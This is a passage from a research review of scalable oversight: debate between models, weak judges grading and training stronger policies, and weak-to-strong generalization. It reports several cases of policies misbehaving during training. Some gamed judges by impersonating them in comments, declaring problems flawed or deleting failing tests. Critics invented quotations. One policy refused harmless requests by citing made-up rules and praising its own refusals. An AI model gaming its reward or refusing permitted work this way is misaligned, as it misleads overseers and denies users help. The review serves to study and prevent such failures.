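| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
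| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Math | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Math | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Math | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

On logic and code, debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points for the Gemini, Opus and larger Qwen pairs, although a simpler prompt reduced the Qwen gain to 7 points. Debate made no significant difference for the other two pairs. Where it helped, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. This is useful for training because rewarding a wrong solution reinforces the error, which is worse than withholding a reward from a correct one.

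Every strong model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, even in the pairs where debate failed. Debate helped only when the critic could also tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge could from the solution alone. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse at this than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was better by only 0.7 points. The judges in these pairs also checked less once they saw a critique. In the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed, gpt-oss-20B checked the solution for itself 82 percent of the time with consultancy but only 31 percent with debate. Otherwise it mostly summarized what the debaters had written. Because both pairs had both problems, the experiment doesn't show how much each one mattered.

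Rebuttals had no measurable benefit. In the pairs where debate helped on logic and code, a single critique led to the same verdict as a full debate 94 to 99 percent of the time, so developers have little reason to continue past the critique when grading.

Debate helped less in math than its gains over consultancy suggest. The gpt-oss judge scored 6.8 points lower with consultancy than with the solution alone, and 6.4 points higher with debate than with consultancy, so debate left it about where it was with the solution alone. Across the three math pairs, only the larger Qwen judge did better with debate than with the solution alone.

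A commenter on the post objected that macro-F1 can favor a judge simply for accepting and rejecting more evenly, which debate encourages. Elasky and colleagues replied with plain accuracy figures, which showed debate still beating consultancy by about 11 points for the Gemini and Opus pairs and by 7.6 for the larger Qwen pair on code, so the main gains seem real. The commenter also argued that a critic free to agree with the solution is part of a better grader, not an opponent in a debate.

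In the pairs that gained from debate on logic and code, the judge's score was within 3 points of the critic's, which suggests that the judge often adopted the critic's opinion. On code, the larger Qwen judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. The critic probably made its mistakes on harder problems, which would explain part of the drop, but the researchers suspect "rubber stamping". If the judge only repeats the critic's opinion, a developer could save money by making the critic the judge. Developers usually keep a weaker judge because they don't trust the stronger model, but these critics had no incentive to mislead anyone.

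### People and models with prior beliefs

A judge usually starts with an opinion. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about technologies that most people know little about. They recorded which statement each judge believed, showed the judge a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and asked again. About half of the human judges started with a false general belief about the topic.

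Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent (from 38 to 53 correct answers out of 92), a significant improvement. A different group, judging with consultancy, went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. These results are encouraging, but the debate group started well below the consultancy group, and its final accuracy was not significantly better than guessing.

The results for language models, when the researchers gave them no particular beliefs, were mixed.

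| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 72% | 48% |

Only GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma's fall were significant. The five larger models had little room to improve because they already knew most of the answers, and all five still did much better than the people after the debate. The results therefore don't show that people are better judges of debates, but they do show that a debate can make a fairly accurate judge worse. Gemma's large fall is also a reason to be careful about using a very weak judge.

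People also tend to defer to a capable model. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told participants that a model was right most of the time but not always, and let them question it about difficult topics. Reading the model's arguments for both answers first did not improve accuracy overall, but it helped when the model's own answer was wrong. In a second study, people who researched the model's answers online became more confident in those answers, even the wrong ones.

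A more capable consultant can be better at persuading a judge to accept a wrong answer. Recchia and colleagues point out that in the 2024 experiments by Khan and colleagues, judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, including when the consultant had to defend a wrong answer. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* reports a similar pattern in a small image task. As the agents became more capable, an unchanged judge became less accurate with consultancy but stayed about as accurate with debate. But debate was barely better than averaging the judge's own verdicts on random parts of the image, and once the researchers trained the judges, debate was about as good as consultancy.

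### Letting the strong models settle it

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let the strong models change their answers. They used 620 expert-level questions on which two models disagreed and one was right. In each of up to five rounds, both models identified the crux, meaning the premise or step behind their disagreement, and each then kept its answer or adopted the other's. A much weaker judge read the exchange and chose an answer.

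| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed positions | 49.2% |
| Two consultants who don't interact | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| The better consultant's first answer, with no judge | 64.6% |

On each question, one of the two models was right, so picking between them at random would give 50 percent accuracy. The weak judges did no better than that with debate, and clearly better with disagreement resolution. But the judge did little judging in disagreement resolution, because the models reached agreement in at least 96 percent of cases and the judge then accepted their answer at least 99.5 percent of the time. Always taking the better consultant's first answer would have been slightly more accurate, although a developer would have to know which consultant is better.

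Jiang and colleagues describe the main failure as an "agreement trap", in which both models settle on the wrong answer. They assume the models are honestly seeking the truth. If both copies of a migration agent wanted the script approved, nothing in this procedure would stop them from agreeing that it was fine. The method also lost its advantage with better judges. For one pair of models, it beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges but did 2.8 to 3.7 points worse with stronger ones.

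### Oversight as a function of the gap

These studies compare a handful of model pairs, which makes it hard to say how help from debate changes as the capability gap grows. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game and rate the players with Elo scores, as in chess. If the overseer has rating E_G and the model trying to defeat it has rating E_H, the overseer wins with probability

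p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

An overseer wins 50 percent of the time against an opponent with an equal rating, and about 9 percent of the time when rated 400 points lower. These ratings measure skill at one kind of oversight. Engels and colleagues predict them from a model's general ability using a line with three parts. The line is flat while the model is too weak to play, then rises, and becomes flat again when further ability no longer helps.

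In debate on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the judge's rating rose with its general ability, while the debaters' ratings hardly changed with theirs. This suggests that better debaters don't necessarily defeat the judge. In a game where one model hid a backdoor in a program and another looked for it, the attacker's rating rose faster than the overseer's. But stronger attackers mainly got better at writing backdoors that worked, and these were no harder to spot.

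A developer might cross a large capability gap in stages, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every stage has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Suppose each 100 points of general ability add 100 points of skill both as overseer and as opponent, and the overseer has a 400-point advantage over an opponent of equal general ability. Overseeing a model 400 points more capable in a single stage then succeeds 50 percent of the time. With two stages of 200 points, each stage succeeds 76 percent of the time, and both succeed about 58 percent of the time. With three stages, the overall chance falls to about 56 percent, because the extra chance to fail outweighs the benefit of smaller gaps.

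The study estimates a success rate of 51.7 percent for debate and 9.4 to 13.5 percent for the other three games, given a gap of 400 points in general ability and the best number of stages. The estimate for debate is barely better than guessing, since a judge who picks a side at random is right 50 percent of the time. A random player almost never wins the other games, so their rates can't be compared directly with debate's.

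On the scale the researchers used, a gap of 400 points means that people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven. The estimate extrapolates from early-2025 models that the researchers had only prompted to deceive the overseer, so it is best read as a rough warning about how quickly a judge's advantage can disappear.

### Systematic errors and juries

In the complexity argument, the judge checks only one of a million statements. If the judge is wrong about 1 percent of them, or about 10,000, a dishonest debater that can predict those mistakes needs to steer the debate to only one of them. A judge that is right about 99 percent of random statements could therefore decide most debates wrongly when one debater is a good enough liar.

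*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* considers a judge that is wrong about at most a small share of statements, but nobody knows which ones. In its proposed debate, Alice defends a claim and Bob tries to refute it, and Bob may change some of the judge's answers. If Alice still wins, her claim doesn't depend on a few judgments that might be mistaken. Some true claims presumably also fail because they depend on one important judgment.

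Voudouris and colleagues (2026) also argue that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and suggest that diverse juries might reduce the risk. Carro and colleagues tested this. Groups of people who voted after reading a debate improved from 43.1 to 62.5 percent correct, and to 65.3 percent when more confident members' votes counted for more. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy further.

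Juries of language models gained less. Voting by three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some of which the researchers had told to hold a false belief, did not significantly improve accuracy after a debate. Requiring three copies to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 percent. Copies tended to adopt the majority's view, and when agreement was optional, outvoted copies that were right gave up their answer more often than outvoted copies that were wrong corrected theirs.

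Juries of seven drawn from five different models did improve through discussion, from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. The jurors also had different assigned personal backgrounds, so the improvement may not be due to the mixture of models alone.

*SLMJury* (2026), a simpler test of small models as judges, found even less benefit. The best jury of three was right 89.61 percent of the time and the best single judge 89.55 percent. The jury added so little because the top judges shared most of their mistakes. When judges debated the verdict among themselves, the group never did better than its strongest member. Kohli's nine judges also tended to make the same mistakes, so together they were worth about two independent votes.

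### Questions without an answer key

All these experiments used questions with known answers, because otherwise nobody could have scored the judges. But developers most want help with tasks that have no such answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* gives the example of writing maintainable code. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a critic could find a hidden assumption in a research proposal or a flaw in an experiment's design, but they haven't tested this.

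Suppose the agent proposes deleting the accounts of customers who haven't ordered for five years, so that the migration takes two hours instead of four. A critic objects that 300 of these customers hold unspent gift vouchers. The judge can check that in the database, so a critic should help here much as it did with code. Now suppose nobody holds a voucher, and the debaters disagree about whether saving two hours of downtime matters more than keeping the order histories of people who will probably never return. Even 20 rounds of debate could fail to produce a statement that settles the question, because the shop has to decide how much each matters.

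Debate could also make such a judge more certain without improving its judgment. When Carro and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either a true or a false general belief, debate moved its answers slightly further toward that belief. Copies with the true belief went from 91.4 to 93.4 percent correct, while those with the false one fell from 13.1 to 8.1 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro, in contrast, corrected itself somewhat. We can tell from the answer key which of these changes were mistakes. If the starting beliefs had been about how much customers' privacy matters, there would have been no answer key, and we would have seen only two groups of judges becoming more confident.

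A developer could test part of this by hiding a fact, such as the vouchers, from a weak judge. After a debate, the judge's verdict should match the one it gives when told the fact directly. If the verdict differs, the debate has either failed to convey the fact or changed how the judge weighs it. The test requires the developer to know the relevant facts in advance, which gets harder as the policy becomes more capable. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that AI-written safety research may rely on arguments that people can't evaluate, and that optimization concentrates its mistakes where reviewers are least likely to catch them. A critic built from the same model may well miss those mistakes too.

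## Training a policy on a weaker judge's verdicts

A judge's mistake in grading a migration affects only one grade unless the developer also trains the agent on those grades. Training on a grade that is too high makes the agent more likely to repeat what it did, and the judge will probably make the same mistake again.

Suppose 70 percent of the agent's migrations are sound and 29 percent have ordinary faults. In the remaining 1 percent, the agent deletes a failing test and gives a plausible reason. The judge accepts 90 percent of the sound migrations, 20 percent of those with ordinary faults and all of those with a deleted test. In a simple form of training, the agent learns after each round to imitate only the migrations the judge accepted, so the share of each kind grows or shrinks according to its acceptance rate.

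| Rounds of training | Migrations the judge accepts | Migrations that are sound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% |
| 4 | 90% | 98% |
| 20 | 91% | 89% |
| 40 | 95% | 51% |
| 60 | 99% | 11% |

At first the judge helps by weeding out ordinary faults. But it accepts work with deleted tests slightly more often than sound work, and after enough rounds of training that small difference outweighs the judge's correct verdicts. If the judge had accepted only 85 percent of the work with deleted tests, training would have eliminated such work. A developer who watched only the acceptance rate would see what looked like steady improvement throughout.

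Real training algorithms are more complicated, but the same two quantities seem to matter. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) multiplied how often a small policy produced each flaw by how often the judge accepted it. The product usually predicted which flaw the policy would exploit first.

### Telling one policy's outputs apart

To rank two agents, a developer averages the judge's scores over many tasks, so many random errors cancel. In training, the judge has to distinguish between several attempts by the same agent at the same task, which often look much alike. Common training algorithms compare each attempt's reward with the average reward for that task. If the judge gives every attempt an 8, no reward differs from the average and the scores provide no training signal, even if 8 is the right average.

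Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured how well judges pick the best of several responses to one prompt, using GPT-5.2's scores as the reference. GPT-5-mini's scores had a correlation of 0.84 with GPT-5.2's overall, but only 0.54 among responses to the same prompt. Choosing GPT-5-mini's top-scored response instead of a random one gave 52 percent of the improvement that choosing GPT-5.2's top-scored response would have given. For the cheaper GPT-4.1-nano, the correlations were 0.49 and 0.29, and the�improvement was only 2 percent of that from GPT-5.2's top-scored response.

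The overall correlation is higher than the correlation within a task because almost any model does well on some tasks, and a judge can raise its overall correlation just by scoring those tasks higher. Suppose differences between tasks account for 80 percent of the variation in both the judge's scores and the true scores. A judge whose average score on each task matched the true average, but who scored the attempts within a task at random, would have an overall correlation of 0.8 and still be useless for choosing between attempts at the same task.

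In the test closest to training, Landesberg had GPT-4.1-mini judge four responses from a single model to each of 24 prompts. The judge's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.70 overall but 0.29 within prompts, and its choices achieved only 2.2 percent of the possible improvement. The sample is tiny, the reference is again GPT-5.2, and Landesberg did not train anything. Still, the results suggest that developers should check a judge on several responses to the same prompt from the policy it will train, because a judge can have a good overall correlation and still rank those responses poorly.

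### Training with and without a critic

In August 2026, Brown-Cohen, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported what happens when a policy keeps training well after it overtakes its judge. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged. The tasks resembled problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard high school competition. The judge could solve about 67 percent of the validation problems. The policy started slightly below that and soon passed it.

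For each solution, the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct, and the policy's reward was the share of votes in its favor. Only the researchers had the true answers, which they used to measure accuracy. They also trained one policy directly on the true answers to see how much better it could do.

With the judge alone, reward kept rising, but accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell. The policy learned to add comments impersonating the judge or an opponent. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained such comments. It also took shortcuts and declared problems flawed. Although nobody had changed the judge, its explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

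In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, which saw the solution and earned a reward when the judge rejected it. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 77.3 percent for training on true answers, so the critic closed about 45 percent of the gap. Accuracy also stayed near its peak for much longer. Brown-Cohen and Kenton consider this stability more important than the extra two points, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

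The 45 percent is a rough figure. It compares three runs without a critic, four with one and a single run on true answers. The statistics also treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Debate training used a quarter of the learning rate and only half of each batch for solutions, so slower training may explain some of its resistance to collapse. But accuracy leveled off about 40 percent of the way through, and neither role improved consistently after that, so the policy does not seem to have been simply heading toward the same collapse more slowly.

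To track the judge, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct solutions that the judge accepts, and FN is the number it rejects. FP is the number of incorrect solutions that it accepts, and TN is the number it rejects. For accept-or-reject verdicts, MCC equals the correlation ρ that determines how many trusted labels a judge can replace.

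Suppose 80 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 72 of them along with 8 of the 20 incorrect ones. The judge is right 84 percent of the time, and its verdicts have a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.5. Then the policy becomes more convincing, and the judge accepts 76 correct and 16 incorrect solutions. The judge is still right 80 percent of the time, but its MCC drops to 0.22.

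In the DeepMind experiment, MCC fell steadily when the judge worked alone but took much longer to fall when it had a critic. Brown-Cohen and Kenton define reward hacking as a falling MCC, which is slightly too broad. If the judge in the example kept its original error rates while the policy became 95 percent accurate, its MCC would fall from 0.5 to 0.33 without any hacking. But the policy trained without a critic became less accurate as its reward rose, so it does seem to have been reward hacking.

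Other remedies did worse. Having the judge choose between two solutions made the policy exploit the judge faster. Requiring short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy, and the policy still exploited the judge later. In preliminary runs, a critic that did not train alongside the solver was no better than no critic. Training mostly overrode an instruction telling the solver to give wrong answers, but the researchers call this a fairly mild test.

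### When the critic exploits the judge

The critic can exploit the judge too. In early DeepMind runs without a length limit, critiques kept getting longer, and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favored long texts. According to Brown-Cohen and Kenton, the solver's accuracy then collapsed. The researchers therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and penalized the critic for going over.

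The critic has an advantage because it can adapt its argument to the solution, while the solver has to prepare for every possible objection. Even with the limits, critics used bold type and capital letters and demanded that the judge reject the solution. Late in training, they rarely conceded, although they were instructed to confirm correct solutions. Brown-Cohen and Kenton tolerate some of this because a developer would keep only the solver after training. But a limit that stops a critic from overwhelming the judge may also stop it from explaining a subtle error. In a migration with 2,000 steps, 150 words may not be enough to show how a change in one file breaks another.

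The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. The policy then exploited it faster. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver answer the critic helped more and brought accuracy close to what the normal judge had achieved with a single critique. With the normal judge, the solver's reply made no difference, much as Elasky and colleagues found without training. But in the debates before the weakened judge, critics often invented quotations, and the solver responded with accusations and capital letters.

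A separate experiment suggests that persuading the judge is a large part of the difficulty. A critic learned well when trained on true answers to classify solutions as correct or incorrect, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the right verdict. A strong model may therefore recognize a wrong solution but be unable to convince a weak judge.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare their experiment with a 2026 one by Wells and colleagues, which had a more mixed result. Wells and colleagues also used a weaker judge to train a solver and a critic on mathematics. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to raise spurious objections even to correct solutions, and the judge increasingly believed the critic. Brown-Cohen and Kenton say one key difference is that Wells and colleagues' policy, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, could solve most of the problems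 before training. They think this is why Wells and colleagues limited how long it could reason.

A solver can improve while its judge gets worse, as long as the judge still accepts correct solutions more often than incorrect ones. Rejecting correct solutions matters more if the developer also wants to use the judge's verdicts after training.

### How much a better judge helps

Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong optimization against any fixed judge, however intelligent, will eventually find the judge's flaws. They also write that reward hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. Wang's *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) tested whether this capability gap or the judge's own quality matters more, using policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school math.

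More accurate judges were harder to fool. When a 1-billion-parameter judge supplied the rewards, the smaller policy's accuracy fell from 33 to 2 percent, while the judge came to accept every answer. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, accuracy stayed at 33 percent and acceptance rose only from 47 to 58 percent. The judge's lead over the policy explained the results less well than the judge's accuracy did. In one planned comparison, a policy fooled a less accurate judge 3.5 times sooner than another policy fooled a more accurate one, even though the less accurate judge had the larger lead over its policy.

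This doesn't refute the DeepMind claim, because nearly all of Wang's judges were at least as large as the policy, and the one smaller judge could solve about as many problems as the policy it judged. Wang's twelve pairings were also too few to formally separate the two explanations. The study still suggests that a developer shouldn't expect a judge to be safe merely because it is more capable than the policy.

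A judge can resist false answers better by working out its own answer first. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a small Qwen3 model trained on its own verdicts about grade-school math. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent, while accuracy, which Zhou had kept low by suppressing written reasoning, stayed around 20 percent. A panel of three judges from different developers still accepted 55 percent of the wrong answers, even though all three had to agree. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before comparing, the share of wrong answers it accepted fell from 71.9 to 1.2 percent. But this judge could solve about 93 percent of the problems. A judge much weaker than the policy would also reject correct answers that it couldn't find itself.

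Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*) compared judges that reason in writing before scoring with judges that give only a score. The tasks were ordinary user requests without an answer key, so they used a larger model, gpt-oss-120B, as the reference judge. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to match its scores, then trained policies on those judges' verdicts.

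On fixed outputs, a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with the reference slightly better than a 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning, scoring 87.8 against 85.9 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. But when the judges were used for training, the smaller one produced policies that the reference scored far higher. Policies trained on judges without reasoning earned nearly perfect rewards from those judges while their scores from the reference kept falling, whereas policies trained on reasoning judges scored high with both their judges and the reference.

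When the researchers read the outputs, however, they found that one of the successful policies had learned to deceive judges. It refused harmless requests, cited made-up rules and praised its own refusals. The reference judge kept giving these responses high scores even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against them. GPT-4.1, judging a separate benchmark, preferred the policy's "creative writing" to a baseline model's about 90 percent of the time. The policy had only 8 billion parameters and was much less capable than the judges it fooled.

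The study therefore measures the gap between two judges and provides little evidence of whether the outputs were good. During training, the judges without reasoning stopped agreeing with the reference, while the reasoning judges kept agreeing with it, partly because they and the reference overrated the same outputs. The reasoning judges probably picked up some of the reference's blind spots when they learned from its written reasoning. The reference gave low scores to policies trained with judges that had learned to reason without that material.

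### Which of a judge's mistakes spread to new tasks

A policy can meet far more tasks after training than the judge graded, so it matters whether the judge's mistakes affect the policy's behavior on the tasks the judge didn't grade. Yue and Vance (2026) studied this in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, using 814 training runs with policies of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The policies answered short factual questions or declined to answer, and most of the judges were of similar size.

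If a judge wrongly accepted one answer, the policy memorized it for that question but gave almost no additional wrong answers to other questions. When a judge was wrong about a whole kind of question, the mistake also affected the policy's answers to new questions of that kind. In one case, a strict judge rejected eleven of twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire. After training, the policy declined to answer 98 percent of the new questions about such capitals that it had previously got right. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it answered 94 percent correctly, which shows that it had not forgotten the answers.

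Yue and Vance could raise the share of refusals from 5 to 90 percent by changing only the twelve verdicts. A majority vote of five judges did not prevent this, because the judges were uncertain about the same things. A weak judge that rejects sound but unfamiliar methods could therefore train an agent to stop using them, and the developer would lose some of the ability that made the stronger model worth training.

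The DeepMind experiment offers similar evidence. The policy's reward on new problems stayed fairly close to its reward on training problems when it trained on the judge's verdicts, but the difference was much larger when it trained on true answers. The researchers suggest that a trick for fooling a judge works on many problems, while mathematical skills are more specific. A few tasks with an exploitable flaw could therefore do disproportionate damage.

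### What mathematics can show about tasks without answers

Researchers can see when reward and accuracy diverge on mathematical problems, whereas the developer of a customer-service agent might never notice. A training method that fails on problems with clear answers probably deserves little trust on vaguer ones. Success in mathematics is weaker evidence about vaguer tasks, because a critic can point to a wrong step in a calculation for the judge to recheck, but there may be no such step that settles whether a message to customers is demeaning.

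The DeepMind test was also harder than ordinary checking in one respect. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a flawed argument can still reach the right answer, so finding a bad step wasn't always enough. A judge of a research proposal could reject it for the flaw alone. The experiment may therefore understate how much critics help with some tasks, and may overstate their help where persuasive writing matters more.

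For tasks without known answers, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training with small models and using a more powerful judge as a stand-in for the truth. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) did something similar for medical and science questions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained small models on the verdicts of either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, gpt-oss-120B. Each grader checked answers against a list of criteria. A panel of three leading models then checked the same answers.

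The researchers looked at the criteria for which the policy had just started to earn credit. With the weak grader, the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent. Many of the wrongly credited answers met only one part of a two-part criterion. On a separate medical benchmark, the score of the policy trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

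A stronger grader didn't fix the rubric. Strong judges preferred the trained model's answers when they used the rubric, but the original model's when they didn't. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. These judgments also come from language models, and Liu and colleagues' results show how such judgments can fail. In the migration, if the rubric rewards a closing report for mentioning the backup, the tests and the row counts, the agent can learn to mention all three every time, and no item deducts points if one of the statements is false.

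## What a strong model learns from a weak supervisor

A developer could use a weak judge's verdicts to train a stronger judge instead of using them to reward an agent. Suppose the weak judge labels 10,000 migrations as safe or unsafe, and a strong model learns to predict the labels. In pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, the strong model may already have learned to recognize scripts that lose data. If so, it only needs the labels to identify which distinction the developer cares about, and labels that are right 80 percent of the time may be good enough for that.

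But the strong model may also be able to predict what the weak judge would say, and those predictions fit the labels better than the correct answers do.

### The first experiments

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), a team at OpenAI, introduced the standard test in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. A larger model, the student, then trained on those labels alone. Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when the student becomes more accurate than the small model that supervised it. For comparison, they trained a copy of the larger model on correct labels and treated its accuracy as the ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

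PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as if its labels had all been correct. In a side experiment on images, the supervisor was right 56.6 percent of the time, the student 64.2 percent, and the ceiling model, which was trained on correct labels, 74.9 percent. The student's PGR was therefore 7.6 / 18.3, or about 0.42. A smaller student was right only 60.7 percent of the time, but its ceiling was 63.7 percent, so its PGR was higher, at 0.58. A high PGR therefore doesn't mean that a student is accurate enough to use, or even that it is more accurate than a student with a lower PGR.

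The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family on three kinds of task.

| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | What raised it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets, some about ethics | Above 20%, and often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, above 40% with small gaps | Training a series of models of increasing size |
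| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | About 10% | First training the student to predict the text of the answers |

The last task, training a reward model, is the closest to judging. PGR on this task almost never exceeded 20 percent, even when the student was only slightly larger than its supervisor. Burns and colleagues could not explain why the results were so much worse than on the language tasks. They also didn't train a policy against any of these reward models, so the experiment doesn't show how accurately a student would judge a policy that had learned to exploit its errors.

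The confidence method replaces each label with a weighted average of the label and the student's rounded prediction. Suppose the weak judge gives a migration a 70 percent chance of being safe, but the student thinks it is probably unsafe, so its prediction rounds to 0. If the student's prediction has a weight of 0.75, the new target is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0, or about 18 percent, and training pushes the student further toward unsafe. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, the method raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25 to nearly 80 percent. It works when the student's initial prediction is better than the label, but it would reinforce the student's mistakes just as readily.

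### Why a student can beat its labels

Suppose the judge mislabels 20 percent of every kind of migration, with no pattern the student can detect. The most common label for each kind is still correct, so a student that learns that label makes no mistakes. Now suppose the judge's only mistake is to accept every migration that drops customers' second addresses, and that these make up 20 percent of the total. The labels are as accurate as before, but a student that fits them learns to accept dropped addresses.

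In 2024, Moses Charikar and colleagues quantified how much a student can improve on its supervisor when both give scores and error is squared. The supervisor's error has a part that follows patterns the student can represent and a part that doesn't. In the simplest case, the student copies the first part and filters out the second, and the mean squares of the two parts add up to the supervisor's mean squared error. For example, a judge might have a mean squared error of 9, of which 4 comes from overrating long closing reports and 5 from quirks that the student can't represent. The student's mean squared error is then 4, an improvement of 5. This improvement equals the mean squared difference between the student's scores and the judge's, which is called the misfit.

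*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) extends the result to other measures of error. Under certain assumptions, the student improves on its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. Developers can't treat all disagreement as progress, however, because the simple result requires that the student can represent the correct answer. If it can't, some of the disagreement is the student's own failure.

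Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, construct two cases in which the supervisors, the students and all the unlabeled data are identical. Training on one of the supervisors reduces squared error by 3 in the first case and increases it by 1 in the second. One can tell the cases apart only with trusted labels. In another of their examples, supervisors that each have an average squared error of 5 produce a student with an error of either 3 or 6, depending on which of the supervisor's errors the student can represent. A slightly less accurate judge may therefore be a better teacher than the most accurate one if the student can't imitate its mistakes.

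The GPT-4 experiments suggest that students learn the intended task but also copy some of their supervisor's errors. When there are only two possible labels, a student can agree with a supervisor that is 80 percent accurate more than 80 percent of the time only if it makes some of the same mistakes. Burns and colleagues often found agreement noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy. But larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to learn them. In preliminary tests with artificial errors, students also did better when the errors were harder to imitate.

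### What pretraining contributes

A student can filter out a judge's errors only if it has a better pattern to fit instead. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated when such patterns appear during pretraining. They trained 154 saved versions of one 7-billion-parameter model and 317 of another, each from a different point in pretraining, to predict which answers people find more helpful or more harmless. The training labels came from a model with about 1 billion parameters.

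The earliest versions did not beat their supervisor, but later versions did, and then their gains leveled off. A student's success depended closely on whether a simple linear classifier could find the right answer in the student's internal representations before it saw any weak labels. This fits the idea that the labels mostly point to something the model has already learned.

Their mathematical model may also explain why the gains level off. With small training steps, the bound on the student's squared error approaches 2φ²/μ², where φ measures the supervisor's systematic bias and μ measures how strongly training pulls the student toward the truth. Doubling the bias quadruples this limit. Good pretraining lets the student reach the limit but doesn't remove the bias. In simulations, students that trained too long drifted back toward their supervisor's level of error.

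*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) proves that in a simple linear model, a student given the right number of labels can beat its teacher even without pretraining and with the same capacity and training method. The student learns too little if it gets too few labels and reproduces the teacher's noise if it gets too many. In a version with a larger student, extra labels are sometimes harmless. A weak judge can produce millions of labels cheaply, so a developer could easily use too many.

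In the GPT-4 experiments, the student's accuracy on the preference task also often rose and then fell during its first pass through the training examples when the gap between supervisor and student was large. Stopping at the best point would have raised performance gap recovered (PGR) by about 5 points on that task and 15 on the language tasks, but finding that point requires correct labels. The same is true of finding when to stop training a policy on a judge's verdicts, before it begins to exploit them.

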